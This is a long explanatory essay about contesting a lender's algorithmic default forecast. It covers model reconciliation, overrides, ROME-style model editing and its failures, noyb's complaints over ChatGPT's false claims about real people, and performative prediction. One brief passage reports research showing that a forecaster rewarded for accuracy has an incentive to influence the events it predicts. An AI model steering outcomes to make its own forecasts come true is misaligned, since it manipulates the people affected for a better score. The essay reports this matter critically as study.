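Even after a successful reconciliation, two models can still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues imagine two reconciled models that agree to within one percentage point for 99 per cent of people. Kasey is among the other 1 per cent. He wants a clear answer about himself, and the models' agreement about almost everyone else doesn't help him.

They admit that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability, but they can promise that few people are in his position. This makes it practical for an institution to treat those people differently. It could give their cases extra review, for example by a panel of experts, or give them the benefit of the doubt by using whichever forecast is more favourable.

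The second remedy would cost Ana's lender little. Suppose the two models put Kasey's chance of default at 0.24 and 0.15, and the lender gains 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default. Lending to people like him then loses an average of 0.20 units per loan if 0.24 is right and earns 0.25 if 0.15 is right. With 100 such people among 10,000 applicants, the lender would lose about 20 units if the higher forecast were right for all of them.

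The models are guaranteed to agree about 99 per cent of people only in the population that the test data represent. If tenants make up 1 per cent of a lender's records but 30 per cent of its new applicants, the models could disagree about every tenant and still meet that standard.

The guarantee can also require a great many records. The number grows roughly as 1/(α³ε²), or about ten billion when α and ε are both 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Measuring the default rate in a single group of that size to the same precision takes about 1/(αε²) records, or a million. Roth and colleagues call their requirement remarkably small because it doesn't increase with the complexity of the models. Ten billion records is still a lot for most lenders, but it is a worst-case figure.

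### What happened when researchers tried it

In practice, Reconcile has needed far fewer rounds than its theoretical limit. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) reports the first experiments with the method, by a team that included Tolbert, one of its designers. They used five datasets on subjects such as income, crime and German consumer loans, and built pairs of models with similar accuracy whose predictions differed by more than 0.20 for at least 5 per cent of people. In 4,517 runs, the algorithm always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limit was never below 344. Disagreement fell to zero in nearly all cases, and accuracy on separate test data generally improved.

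The German dataset has only 1,000 loans, and the researchers used a fifth of each dataset to reconcile the models, which is 200 loans in this case. A region covering 5 per cent of those would contain about ten borrowers, too few to measure a default rate reliably. Two models can give Ana the same prediction after a shift based on ten people, but she would have little reason to trust it.

With more than two models, the order of the comparisons also affects the result. On the income data, reconciling the same kind of collection of models gave a final squared error of 0.146 in one order and 0.155 in another. A lender could therefore try several orders and keep the one that refused Ana, unless someone fixed the order beforehand. Reconciling the models one after another gave lower errors than a majority vote or a random choice of model, but averaging the models did better when the task was to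 predict a numerical quantity.

Reconcile handled bad models much better than majority voting did. When the researchers replaced good models with random ones, two or three replacements were enough to spoil the majority vote, but Reconcile stayed accurate as long as one good model remained. This is because Reconcile checks each model against outcomes instead of counting them all equally, as a vote does.

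Behzad and colleagues also prove that reconciliation with a model that is accurate for a minority group can make a worse model more accurate for that group. But the proof requires the group to make up at least √(4ε + 3α) of the population. This is 97 per cent at the settings in their experiments, so the theorem doesn't apply to any minority at those settings. Their experiment is better evidence. They gave one model random forecasts for a racial minority, and after reconciliation it was almost as accurate for that group as the other model.

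### A better forecast can lead to worse decisions

Ana's loan depends on which side of 0.20 her prediction falls, but Reconcile does not use that threshold. Two models that give her 0.19 and 0.21 agree by its standard, although only one of them gets her the loan.

A more serious problem is that the corrected model can make worse decisions than the original. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) proves this with an example of two equally large groups of patients. Nobody in the first group is ill and everybody in the second is, and a hospital treats anyone whose forecast is above 0.5. The following numbers fit the example.

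| | Healthy group | Ill group | Share of wrong decisions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.40 | 0.20 | half | 0.40 |
| Second model | 0.60 | 0.40 | all | 0.36 |
| First model after reconciliation | 0.60 | 0.40 | all | 0.36 |

The first model's average forecast is 0.30, and half of the patients are ill, so Reconcile raises that model's forecasts by 0.20. The two models now agree completely, and the first model's squared error has fallen. But the hospital would now treat every healthy patient and no ill ones, whereas before it would have left the healthy ones alone.

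Both models in this example are terrible, since they rank the healthy patients as more likely to be ill. The same thing can happen on a smaller scale in a reasonable model, because the same shift applies to everyone in a region and can move some people across the threshold in the wrong direction. In Ana's region, the shift would also lead to approval for any borrower whose forecast fell from 0.29 to 0.18, even if borrowers with an original forecast of 0.29 had defaulted at that rate.

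Du and colleagues propose an algorithm, ReDCal, which looks for people for whom the two models lead to different decisions. It first shifts the less accurate model's forecasts for those people, as Reconcile does. It then separates the people who would be accepted under the shifted forecasts from those who would be refused, and corrects the forecasts in each group until they match the outcomes. The decisions can then get worse by no more than a small amount that the user sets in advance. In tests on photographs of everyday objects and of skin lesions, ReDCal reduced the losses from wrong decisions more than Reconcile did, but improved squared error less. In a dispute about a loan, reducing the losses from wrong decisions is usually more important than improving squared error.

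### Using the method to settle a dispute

Ana can't build model B herself, because she has no records of other borrowers. The lender could build it, but has little reason to look for a model that proves its own wrong. A regulator, a consumer organisation or a rival lender would have more reason to look. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that training several models to the required standard would burden lenders. They reply that a right to contest a decision is empty without evidence, and suggest that the GDPR's right to an explanation arguably already covers how much equally good models disagree about a person.

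A rival model does not have to be good to be admissible. If Ana's adviser submitted a model that gave every borrower a zero chance of default, the algorithm would raise that model's forecasts to correct them against the outcomes. It would change the lender's model only where the lender's own forecasts failed. The rival could also use information that the lender's model ignores, such as rent payments, if someone had recorded it for the borrowers in the test data.

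She may not need a rival model. Roth and colleagues also describe a "contestable model", which has outcome data reserved for disputes. Anyone can challenge it by naming a group, such as nurses who rent and have recently changed jobs. If the group is large enough and its average forecast is far enough from its outcome rate, the model shifts its forecasts for that group; otherwise, the challenge fails.

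When many people challenge a model, some can win by luck. If 100 borrowers each name a group for which the model is correct, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about five will succeed. Roth and colleagues add random noise to the comparisons, which makes it harder to exploit quirks of the dataset. They also limit the number of successful challenges, which does little harm because each success lowers the model's error, which can only fall so far. The number of challenges that one dataset can support then grows exponentially with its size.

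The lender normally holds the outcome data, so it could choose a year when its model did well or test on borrowers it has already used for training. Having an auditor hold the data would remove that opportunity. It would also protect the lender from challengers who had studied the records before choosing a group.

The guarantee holds only if both sides accept the same data, agree on what the data represent, and are prepared in good faith to change their models when the outcomes contradict them. A lender can break the last condition by conceding that its forecasts for the 2,000 were too high but keeping them anyway, and Reconcile cannot force it to change them.

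The first condition may fail for better reasons. Ana might say that the test data come from a recession, or that they contain false debts like the one in her file. The lender might count a borrower as defaulting after 60 days without payment, while the rival model's builders wait for 90. Höltgen observes that defining the predicted event involves value judgements, such as a forecaster's decision about how much rain counts as rain. Two models of different events can both be right, so their disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong.

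The missing outcomes of refused applicants are an even greater obstacle. The 14 per cent figure in Ana's example is available only if somebody once lent to people like her. If nobody did, the two models can go on giving different forecasts for her indefinitely, and the lender's records won't show which is more accurate.

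## Choosing what to change in the model

Suppose the lender accepts that 0.24 is too high for Ana. It could override her forecast by hand, shift the forecasts of a whole group as reconciliation does, retrain the model on corrected data, edit the model's parameters, or stop using the forecast. Any of these could get Ana her loan, but they affect different people, and mistakes are much easier to notice with some than with others.

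| Change | Who else it affects | How long it lasts | How a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override Ana's forecast | Nobody directly | Until someone runs the model on her file again | Hardly at all for one person; many overrides can be checked together |
| Shift a group's forecasts | Everyone in the group | Until the model or the mix of applicants changes | The group's default rate differs from its new average forecast |
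| Retrain on corrected data | Potentially every applicant | Until the next retraining, if the lender keeps the corrected records | Worse forecasts for borrowers left out of the training data |
| Edit the parameters | People whose records resemble Ana's | Until retraining or another edit undoes it | Forecasts move for people the edit wasn't meant to affect |
| Stop using the forecast | Every applicant | Until the lender adopts a replacement | Losses rise, or the lender refuses more people |

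An override is easy to lose. If Ana applies for a credit card next spring, the model will return 0.24 again, and the card department will not know about the override unless the lender has stored it and the reason for it where staff there will see them.

Retraining the model may do nothing for Ana, because it learns from borrowers whose 12 months are over and her record isn't in the training data. Retraining helps only if earlier borrowers' files contained similar errors, and it can then raise other people's forecasts. Suppose 1,000 past borrowers had an unpaid debt on file, but 200 of the debts belonged to somebody else. If 35 per cent of the real debtors defaulted and 15 per cent of those wrongly listed did, the model learned a default rate of 31 per cent for people with this entry. Once the lender removes the false entries and retrains the model, that rate rises to 35 per cent, and so does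 the forecast risk for new applicants who really have an unpaid debt.

The lender could also give up forecasting. Suppose that 500 applicants have a forecast of 0.10, another 500 have 0.30, and the forecasts are right. The lender accepts only the first group and earns 450 − 200 = 250 units. Without forecasts it might accept everyone, including the 350 people in the second group who will repay, but it would then gain 800 units and lose 800, making no profit. It would probably ask loan officers to choose instead, and Ana would have to dispute their judgement.

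### The cost of granting every dispute

Each override costs the lender little, so it might be tempted to grant every dispute. Suppose 1,000 applicants at 0.24 all complain, the lender resets them all to 0.10, and 240 of them default. With the original forecasts, the mean squared error is 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.1824. With the new ones, it is

(240 × 0.90² + 760 × 0.10²) / 1,000 = 0.2020

The error rises by 0.0196, which is (0.24 − 0.10)². The lender now accepts all 1,000 applicants, earning 760 units from those who repay and losing 960 on those who default. It is 200 units worse off than if it had refused them.

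Those 200 units pay for loans to 760 people who repay, which some lenders or governments might think worthwhile. But a lender that wants this result can raise its threshold to 0.25 without changing the forecasts. It would make the same loans and would know to expect 240 defaults instead of 100.

A mistake on this scale is obvious afterwards, because 240 defaults is almost 15 standard deviations above the number expected from a forecast of 0.10. The same mistake can be hard to detect when there are few overrides. Among 20 people reset to 0.10, the lender would expect two defaults if that forecast were correct and about five if 0.24 were correct. Even if 0.10 were correct, there would be five or more defaults about 4 per cent of the time.

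### People like Ana who did not complain

Whether the lender must make the same change for other people depends on why it made the change for Ana. If it lowered her forecast because only 14 per cent of the 2,000 borrowers in her region defaulted, its reason applies to everyone in that region. The lender would find it hard to justify keeping a number it knows is too high for the others just because they haven't objected. The GDPR's accuracy principle also applies whether or not anyone complains.

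If the lender made the change because of Ana's job contract, the reason applies only to people with such a contract, and the lender has to ask to find out who has one. If it made an exception out of goodwill, it has learned nothing about anyone else's risk. Requiring the lender to extend every such exception to others would probably make it stop granting them. A reasonable rule would require the lender to record its reason and apply the change wherever that reason holds.

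Institutions often prefer to settle with the people who complain. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analyses 43 disputes over AI systems, most of them well publicised. In one, an algorithm that Arkansas used to allocate home care sharply cut the hours of nearly half of the recipients in 2016. The state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted a wider audit or a change to the algorithm. Recipients without a lawyer could have had the same grounds for complaint.

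The British government did the opposite in 2020, after an algorithm assigned A-level grades to students whose exams had been cancelled. The algorithm lowered nearly 40 per cent of the grades that teachers had proposed. After protests, the government reinstated the teachers' grades for everyone, including students who hadn't protested. No student had sat the exam, so nobody could prove which grade was right.

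An override can treat Ana differently from someone with an identical record. A model whose only inputs are the entries in the file must give them both the same forecast, so editing it to change Ana's forecast also changes the forecast for everyone whose record matches hers, and usually for some people whose records are only similar.

### How model editing works

Researchers have developed model editing mainly to change individual facts in language models without retraining them. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential early method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). In one of the paper's examples, the edit makes a model place Seattle's Space Needle tower in Paris.

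"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first looked for the part of the model that recalls facts about a named subject. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL the start of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then repeated the run with random noise added to the subject's name. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored one internal state at a time to see which would bring the answer back. Restoring a single middle-layer state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Further tests pointed to the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, which process each token separately.

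ROME treats one matrix W in such a layer as a lookup table. The matrix multiplies the key, a list of numbers that stands for the subject, to produce the value, another list that carries what the model has learned about the subject.

1. Find the key k\*. Put the subject's name after 50 short random texts, record the numbers that reach the matrix at the last token of the name, and average them.
2. Find the new value v\*. Search for the output that makes the model most likely to answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a".
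3. Change the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves v\*, so the edited matrix gives the new value for the Space Needle. C is KKᵀ, where K contains the keys of other text, and Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia. Of all the matrices that turn k\* into v\*, Ŵ changes the values of those other keys least, measured by squared error. The output for any other key k changes by Λ(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k), which is zero if the two keys are unrelated, as measured by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k. The method is called rank-one because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row.

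The same formula works on the lender's logistic regression. W is the model's list of coefficients, k\* is Ana's record, and v\* is the log odds the lender wants for her. Suppose the lender wants to lower her forecast from 0.24 to 0.19 by changing only the coefficients for renting and for being new in a job. Half of its borrowers rent, a tenth are new in their jobs, and the two are independent. The formula puts 90 per cent of the change on the job coefficient, because fewer borrowers are new in their jobs than rent.

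A homeowner at 0.24 who is also new in his job would fall to about 0.195 and get a loan. A tenant at 0.24 who has been in her job for years would fall only to 0.235, and the lender would still refuse her. The formula has kept the total change small, but nobody has checked whether the homeowner is a better risk than the model estimated.

Researchers test an edit for success, generalisation and locality. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) defines success as giving the new answer to the edited question, generalisation as giving it when the question is reworded, and locality as leaving unrelated answers unchanged. Meng and colleagues inserted false facts into GPT-2 XL and counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. This happened for 100.0 per cent of the edited statements and 96.4 per cent of the reworded ones. For similar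 subjects whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was more probable than the false one 75.4 per cent of the time after editing, down from 78.1 per cent before.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" presents ROME as a way to study how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for large-scale correction. ROME changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Editing the model's answers about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's best-known landmark.

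### How edits hold up in use

Later tests under more realistic conditions gave much worse results. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct a Llama 2 model's wrong answers to questions. The edited models answered 38.5 per cent of those questions correctly on average, whereas earlier evaluations had reported about 96 per cent.

Much of the difference came from how the earlier evaluations worked. They gave the model the correct preceding tokens as it produced each part of its answer, and they cut off its reply at the length of the correct answer. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" but then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". When Yang and colleagues let a Llama 3 model finish its replies naturally, ROME's success rate in one comparison fell from 95.4 to 47.8 per cent.

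Repeated edits did more damage. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, the average success rate was about 10 per cent, though the best method, a form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5 per cent. Locality averaged 21.3 per cent, so the edits also disrupted most unrelated answers. A lender that edited its model for each dispute could therefore lose earlier corrections as it made new ones.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, found a similar gap with newer methods. AlphaEdit's success rate fell from 96.16 to 78.00 per cent when they stopped supplying parts of the correct answer, and UltraEdit's fell from 89.88 to 58.50. When given the old and new answers as multiple-choice options, the edited models often chose the old one, even though they produced the new one when asked to write an answer. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance.

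Some edits may work by attaching the new answer to the question's wording, regardless of what the question means. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested this with negated questions, for which the new answer should be wrong, and concluded that most of the apparent success came from such shortcuts.

Researchers disagree about how much editing harms a model's other abilities. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, found that changing the weights consistently damaged those abilities. They argue that this happens because a model's internal states vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. The effect of an edit in a given direction, relative to the normal variation there, is √n|c|/σ, where c is the size of the change, n is the number of samples, and σ measures how much the samples vary in that direction.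 In the layers of a Llama model that they measured, the largest σ was more than a million times the smallest, so a small change could overwhelm the normal signal in directions where σ is small.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports no observable loss of general ability on six benchmarks. It studied a different type of model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The benchmarks all required one-token answers, so damage to longer reasoning might not have shown up.

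Edits can also disappear when developers train the model further. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that AlphaEdit's changes were easier to remove than those of MEMIT, a successor to ROME. For another method, fine-tuning removed a larger share of the edits as their number grew. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that edits are lost because they often change only certain layers or rely on a single phrasing, whereas a model learns most facts from many phrasings during its original training.

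Yang and colleagues and Gu and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the exact percentages may not carry over to those. Ren and colleagues found a simpler method that did better than every weight-editing method they tried. It stores the new facts as text outside the model and retrieves the relevant ones when someone asks a question. Corrections are also easier to inspect this way, because a person can read the stored text and delete it.

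### An edit needs a target

Somebody has to supply the new answer before ROME can start, because v\* is defined as the value that makes that answer likely. If a model gives the wrong birthplace for someone, the right one is on their birth certificate, but no document contains the right replacement for Ana's 0.24.

Someone could still edit a language model to answer "10 per cent" whenever asked about Ana's risk of default. The edit could pass the tests of success, generalisation and locality even if 0.24 had been the better forecast, because those tests check only whether the model gives the answer the editor chose. Because ROME's key represents the subject's name, the change would amount to an override for Ana, stored among billions of parameters where a loan officer would never find it.

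In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that even for ordinary facts, supplying the new answer isn't enough to determine how a model's beliefs should change. Under Bayesian reasoning, their standard for rational revision, how far a new fact should change the model's other beliefs depends on its existing assumptions and the strength of the evidence. But a typical edit request consists of a prompt and an answer, with no source or supporting evidence. A request to stop asserting something is even less specific, because it gives no replacement answer. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be little reason to prefer any one of the many other places he might live.

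To measure the problem, Hase and colleagues trained a small language model, with 83 million parameters, on sentences about an artificial world. In this world, facts about a person make other facts more likely. Where someone studied, for example, affects their probable occupation. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences to calculate how every probability should change after an edit. The edited language model always gave the new answer to the edited statement. But when the edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, its agreement with the Bayesian model fell from 97 per cent to 1 per cent.

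A language model can express uncertainty in two ways, and an edit to one may leave the other unchanged. It can assign an 80 per cent probability to an answer, or it can output the words "I am 80 per cent sure". A model edited to state a 10 per cent risk of default for Ana might still assign the same probability as before to the words "she will default".

Their Bayesian model suggests finding a target for a forecast by specifying the new evidence and its weight, then calculating the result. For Ana's job contract, the result was 0.112. But that calculation already gives the lender its corrected forecast, without any edit to the model. If the lender wants job contracts to count for other applicants too, it can add a field for them and retrain.

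The experiment used a tiny model, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger one might revise its answers better. Evidence from somewhat larger models is not encouraging. *DeltaLogic* (2026) tested whether models changed a conclusion when a premise in the prompt changed, without any editing of weights. Qwen3-1.7B got 66.7 per cent of 30 problems right before the change and 46.7 per cent after it. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B reached 40 per cent by never giving a definite answer. Both models are still small, as is the sample of 30 problems.

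*BeliefShift* (2026), which cites the critique, studies how well models track a user's changing opinions, and separates changes that follow new evidence from drift caused by the model. This distinction helps identify unjustified revisions, but it doesn't show what number should replace a disputed forecast.

Editing a model's opinion may be the closest studied case to editing its forecast, since an opinion often has no agreed right answer either. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that several common methods changed opinions only superficially. The edited models left out evidence for their new opinion or gave evidence against it. The edits weakened further under repeated questioning and also affected opinions about other people and issues. A model whose forecast was edited this way might still give reasons that support the old number.

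### False statements about named people

Language models also make false statements about real people. A developer may be unable to correct these statements, even though they should be easier to correct than forecasts because the truth is already known.

The privacy group noyb has made two complaints against OpenAI about such statements. The first, filed with Austria's data protection authority in April 2024, concerned a wrong birthday that ChatGPT gave for noyb's founder (IAPP, 2024). According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. A block resembles an override because it stops some outputs without changing the model.

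The second complaint, which noyb (2025) sent to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, was about a far more harmful statement. Fortune (2025) reports that when Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but Euronews (2025) notes that the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and gender of his children, which could make the false claims more believable.

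According to a news report on Youboox, noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning would need a target answer here too. "He did not murder his sons" denies the false story but doesn't answer the question of who Holmen is, and for a private person the best answer may be "I don't know."

ChatGPT later stopped repeating the story, which noyb attributes to the chatbot's use of web search, according to heise online. If so, the improvement came from retrieving outside text, and the false association may remain in the model. It is hard to check whether the model contains that association. The Decoder could not reproduce the story in ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and pointed out that without the full chat history nobody could rule out that Holmen's earlier prompts had influenced the output.

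After the second complaint, OpenAI said it was still reviewing the case and researching ways to improve accuracy, The Decoder reports. News coverage from the time of the filings mentions no ruling on whether blocking an output satisfies the GDPR.

### When institutions abandon the system

Institutions sometimes respond to a dispute by abandoning the system. In the collection by Pi and colleagues, 16 of the 43 cases list abandonment among their outcomes, including 8 of the 15 cases about bias and allocation. Only 5 list a technical repair.

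The 37 per cent figure is not the chance that a person who challenges a system will end its use. The researchers relied on public sources and chose cases for their variety, so quiet disputes like Ana's are largely missing. They also count suspended features as abandonment, and a few of the cases concern a contract or a data centre instead of a model used to make decisions about people.

Institutions abandoned models quickly when the harm was obvious and they had an easy alternative. Stanford's hospital dropped an algorithm for allocating COVID-19 vaccines within days, after it left out frontline staff, and let people decide instead. Ana's lender could let its loan officers decide, but the harm is harder to see because a refusal at 0.24 looks much the same whether or not the forecast is right.

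Abandoning a model may not be permanent either. Arkansas replaced its home care algorithm with another tool in 2019, and litigation continued until a settlement in 2023. Disabled people in Idaho won a case over the formula that set their care budgets, and the state agreed in 2017 to replace it. A court held the responsible department in contempt in 2025 because of delays, and the change was still incomplete in 2026.

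## Allowing for the forecast's effect on the outcome

All these ways of changing a model assume that Ana's chance of defaulting is the same whatever number the lender gives her, but often it isn't. If the lender charged people above 0.20 a higher interest rate instead of refusing them, some would default because of the higher instalments, so the forecast would help cause the event it predicts.

A prediction is performative if issuing it changes the chance of the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this kind of forecast its name and used a bank's interest rates as an example. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", does something instead of describing something.

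### A forecast that makes itself true

Suppose people with Ana's record default on 30 per cent of costly loans and 12 per cent of cheap ones. The lender gives a costly loan to anyone whose forecast risk of default is above 20 per cent and a cheap loan to everyone else.

| Forecast the lender issues | Loan | Share who default | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | cheap | 0.12 | 0.106 |
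| 0.20 | cheap | 0.12 | 0.112 |
| 0.24 | costly | 0.30 | 0.214 |
| 0.30 | costly | 0.30 | 0.210 |

Ana gets the costly loan because the model puts her risk of default at 0.24. When the lender checks the results for people like her a year later, it will find that 30 per cent defaulted and conclude that 0.24 was too low, although she had complained that it was too high. If it had given them all 0.12, 12 per cent would have defaulted. Either 0.30 or 0.12 would match the outcomes if the lender issued it, so comparing forecasts with outcomes can't show which is the correction.

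The forecast of 0.12 has the better squared error only because a rare event is easier to predict than a fairly common one. If the costly loan ruined 95 per cent of borrowers, a forecast of 0.95 would have an average squared error of 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, and would score better than 0.12.

A better reason to prefer 0.12 is that fewer people default. The lender may also prefer it. If the lender earns 1 unit on a repaid cheap loan and loses 4 on a default, it makes an average of 0.88 − 0.48 = 0.40 units per cheap loan. The costly loan is equally profitable only if the lender earns about 2.3 units on each one repaid. If it earns 3, the lender makes more money from the forecast that harms Ana. Ana and the lender then have a conflict of interest, which no measure of accuracy can resolve.

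### What retraining finds

Perdomo and colleagues describe these effects with a distribution map, written D(θ). Here θ stands for a model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when an institution uses that model. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on data that stay the same. When the data depend on the model, there are two different things to look for:

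- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data it produces. In symbols, θ = θ_PS minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), where ℓ is the loss and Z is drawn from D(θ_PS).
- A model is performatively optimal if its loss on the data it produces is no higher than any other model's loss on the data that the other model produces. In symbols, θ = θ_PO minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), where Z is drawn from D(θ).

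For the priced loans, forecasts of 0.30 and 0.12 are both stable, but only 0.12 is optimal under squared error. A lender that starts at 0.24 sees 30 per cent of these borrowers default, retrains its model to 0.30, and stays there. Its records contain no cheap loans to people like Ana, so they give it no reason to try a lower forecast.

Even when there is only one stable model, it may not be the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same formula works for two equally large groups of borrowers. Suppose a model forecasts default rates of 0.5 + θ and 0.5 − θ for the two groups, and their actual rates are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. A more extreme forecast then makes the outcomes more extreme. Before anyone uses the model, the riskier group defaults 70 per cent of the time. Once the lender forecasts 0.70 for this group, the rate rises to 74 per cent. Retraining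 moves the forecast to 0.74, then to 0.748, and eventually to 0.75, where it matches the actual default rate.

At that point the average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal model has a slightly lower error of 0.1833. It gives the riskier group a forecast of about 0.83, but about 77 per cent of the group default, so it exaggerates their risk and causes extra defaults among them. Its error is lower because it pushes both groups' default rates further from one half, where outcomes are hardest to predict.

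A forecaster rewarded for accuracy therefore has a reason to influence events as well as predict them. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study this problem in an AI system that answers questions about a world its answers can change. They want each prediction to match what the system believes after announcing it.

Retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how much the data can shift when the parameters change, γ how strongly the loss function curves, and β how quickly its slope can change. If the loss also can't change too quickly with the data, the stable and optimal models must be close, and they get closer as ε falls. Thresholds generally break these conditions, because a tiny change in the forecast can have a large effect. For example, raising Ana's forecast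 from 0.20 to 0.21 raises her risk of default from 0.12 to 0.30.

It is also much easier to check that a model is stable than that it is optimal. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a stable model only has to be the best one for the data it produces, whereas showing that a model is optimal means comparing it with every alternative on the data each would produce. To do that, Ana's lender would have to know how people like her would fare with loans it has never given them.

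### When no forecast is right

Now suppose everyone gets the same loan, but the lender gives debt advice and a flexible payment plan to anyone with a forecast above 0.20. This help reduces the default rate for people like Ana from 30 per cent to 10 per cent.

If the lender's forecast is above 0.20, people like Ana get help and default at a rate of 0.10. Otherwise they get no help and default at a rate of 0.30. No forecast can therefore match the default rate it leads to. A forecast of 0.30 is too high, for example, and one of 0.10 is too low. A lender that retrained its model each year would alternate between these two forecasts, helping people like Ana every other year. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme version, in which retraining produces forecasts of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for ever.

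The squared error is lowest for a forecast just above the threshold. It is 0.102 at 0.21, compared with 0.13 at 0.30 and 0.25 at 0.10. A forecast of 0.21 is about twice the default rate that follows, but it gets Ana the help while exaggerating her risk only a little.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people's reactions to a published forecast could falsify it. The forecaster could allow for the reaction, but people would then react to the revised forecast, and so on.

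In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper by Herbert Simon on election predictions showed that a correct forecast can still be possible despite this regress. Let r(p) be the share of people who default when the lender gives them the forecast p. A forecast comes true if r(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of r. Since r(p) is always between 0 and 1, the difference r(p) − p can't be negative when p is 0 or positive when p is 1. If r is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the difference must therefore be zero for at least one p from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true.

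For example, the lender could give more help to people with higher forecasts, so that r(p) = 0.30 − 0.25p. If it starts with a forecast of 0.30, the default rate is 0.225. A forecast of 0.225 leads to a rate of about 0.244, and a forecast of 0.244 leads to 0.239. The revised forecasts approach 0.24, and a forecast of 0.24 leads to a default rate of 0.24. *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani's later reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, says that this regress of revisions originally led people to believe that correct public prediction might be impossible in the social sciences.

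The argument fails with the threshold for help because the default rate drops from 0.30 to 0.10 without passing through 0.20. The rate also jumps when the lender prices loans by forecast, but upwards. If the default rate never falls as the forecast rises, at least one forecast matches the default rate it produces, even if the rate jumps.

A fixed point can be hard to find and may not be a good result for anyone. There may also be several, as with the priced loans. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

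### Choosing forecasts at random

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that random choice can produce calibrated forecasts even when the outcome jumps at a threshold. In the example with help, the lender could give a forecast of 0.20 to 500 of 1,000 borrowers, chosen at random, and 0.2001 to the rest. The first 500 would get no help, and 150 of them would default. The other 500 would get help, and 50 of them would default. In total, 20 per cent would default, which is almost exactly the average forecast.

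An auditor who rounded the forecasts to two decimal places would find them perfectly calibrated, but one who separated 0.20 from 0.2001 would find a default rate of 30 per cent at the first and 10 per cent at the second. Perdomo's guarantee for this kind of example covers only tests that change smoothly with the forecast, so it doesn't cover a test that separates these two values.

The lender would also be denying help to 500 people only to make its forecasts come true. If it helped everyone, there would be 100 defaults instead of 200. Ana could fairly object to a correction that made her forecast calibrated by deciding at random whether she got a payment plan.

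Perdomo's method can find such forecasts for many groups at once, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n outcomes. It makes one forecast at a time, using the outcomes so far to choose the next, then picks at random among the rules it has used. If a lender waited 12 months for each outcome, 1,000 rounds would take 1,000 years, so the lender would have to update its forecasts in batches.

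He also shows how inaccurate a calibrated forecast can be. In his example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above any forecast up to 0.5 and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who mixes 0.5 with a number just above it passes every smooth test, but has an average squared error of about 0.25, the highest of any forecast. Announcing 0 or 1 would give an error of only 0.01, because the event would almost always turn out as announced. The choice between 0 and 1 depends on whether anyone wants the event to happen.

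### Telling Ana what the lender expects

The lender can affect Ana's outcome through the loan it offers, and perhaps also by telling her the forecast. The British brain scientist Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that this second kind of effect limits what a person has to believe about her own future choices. He was willing to assume that the brain works like a machine and that an observer with complete knowledge of it could predict everything the person will do.

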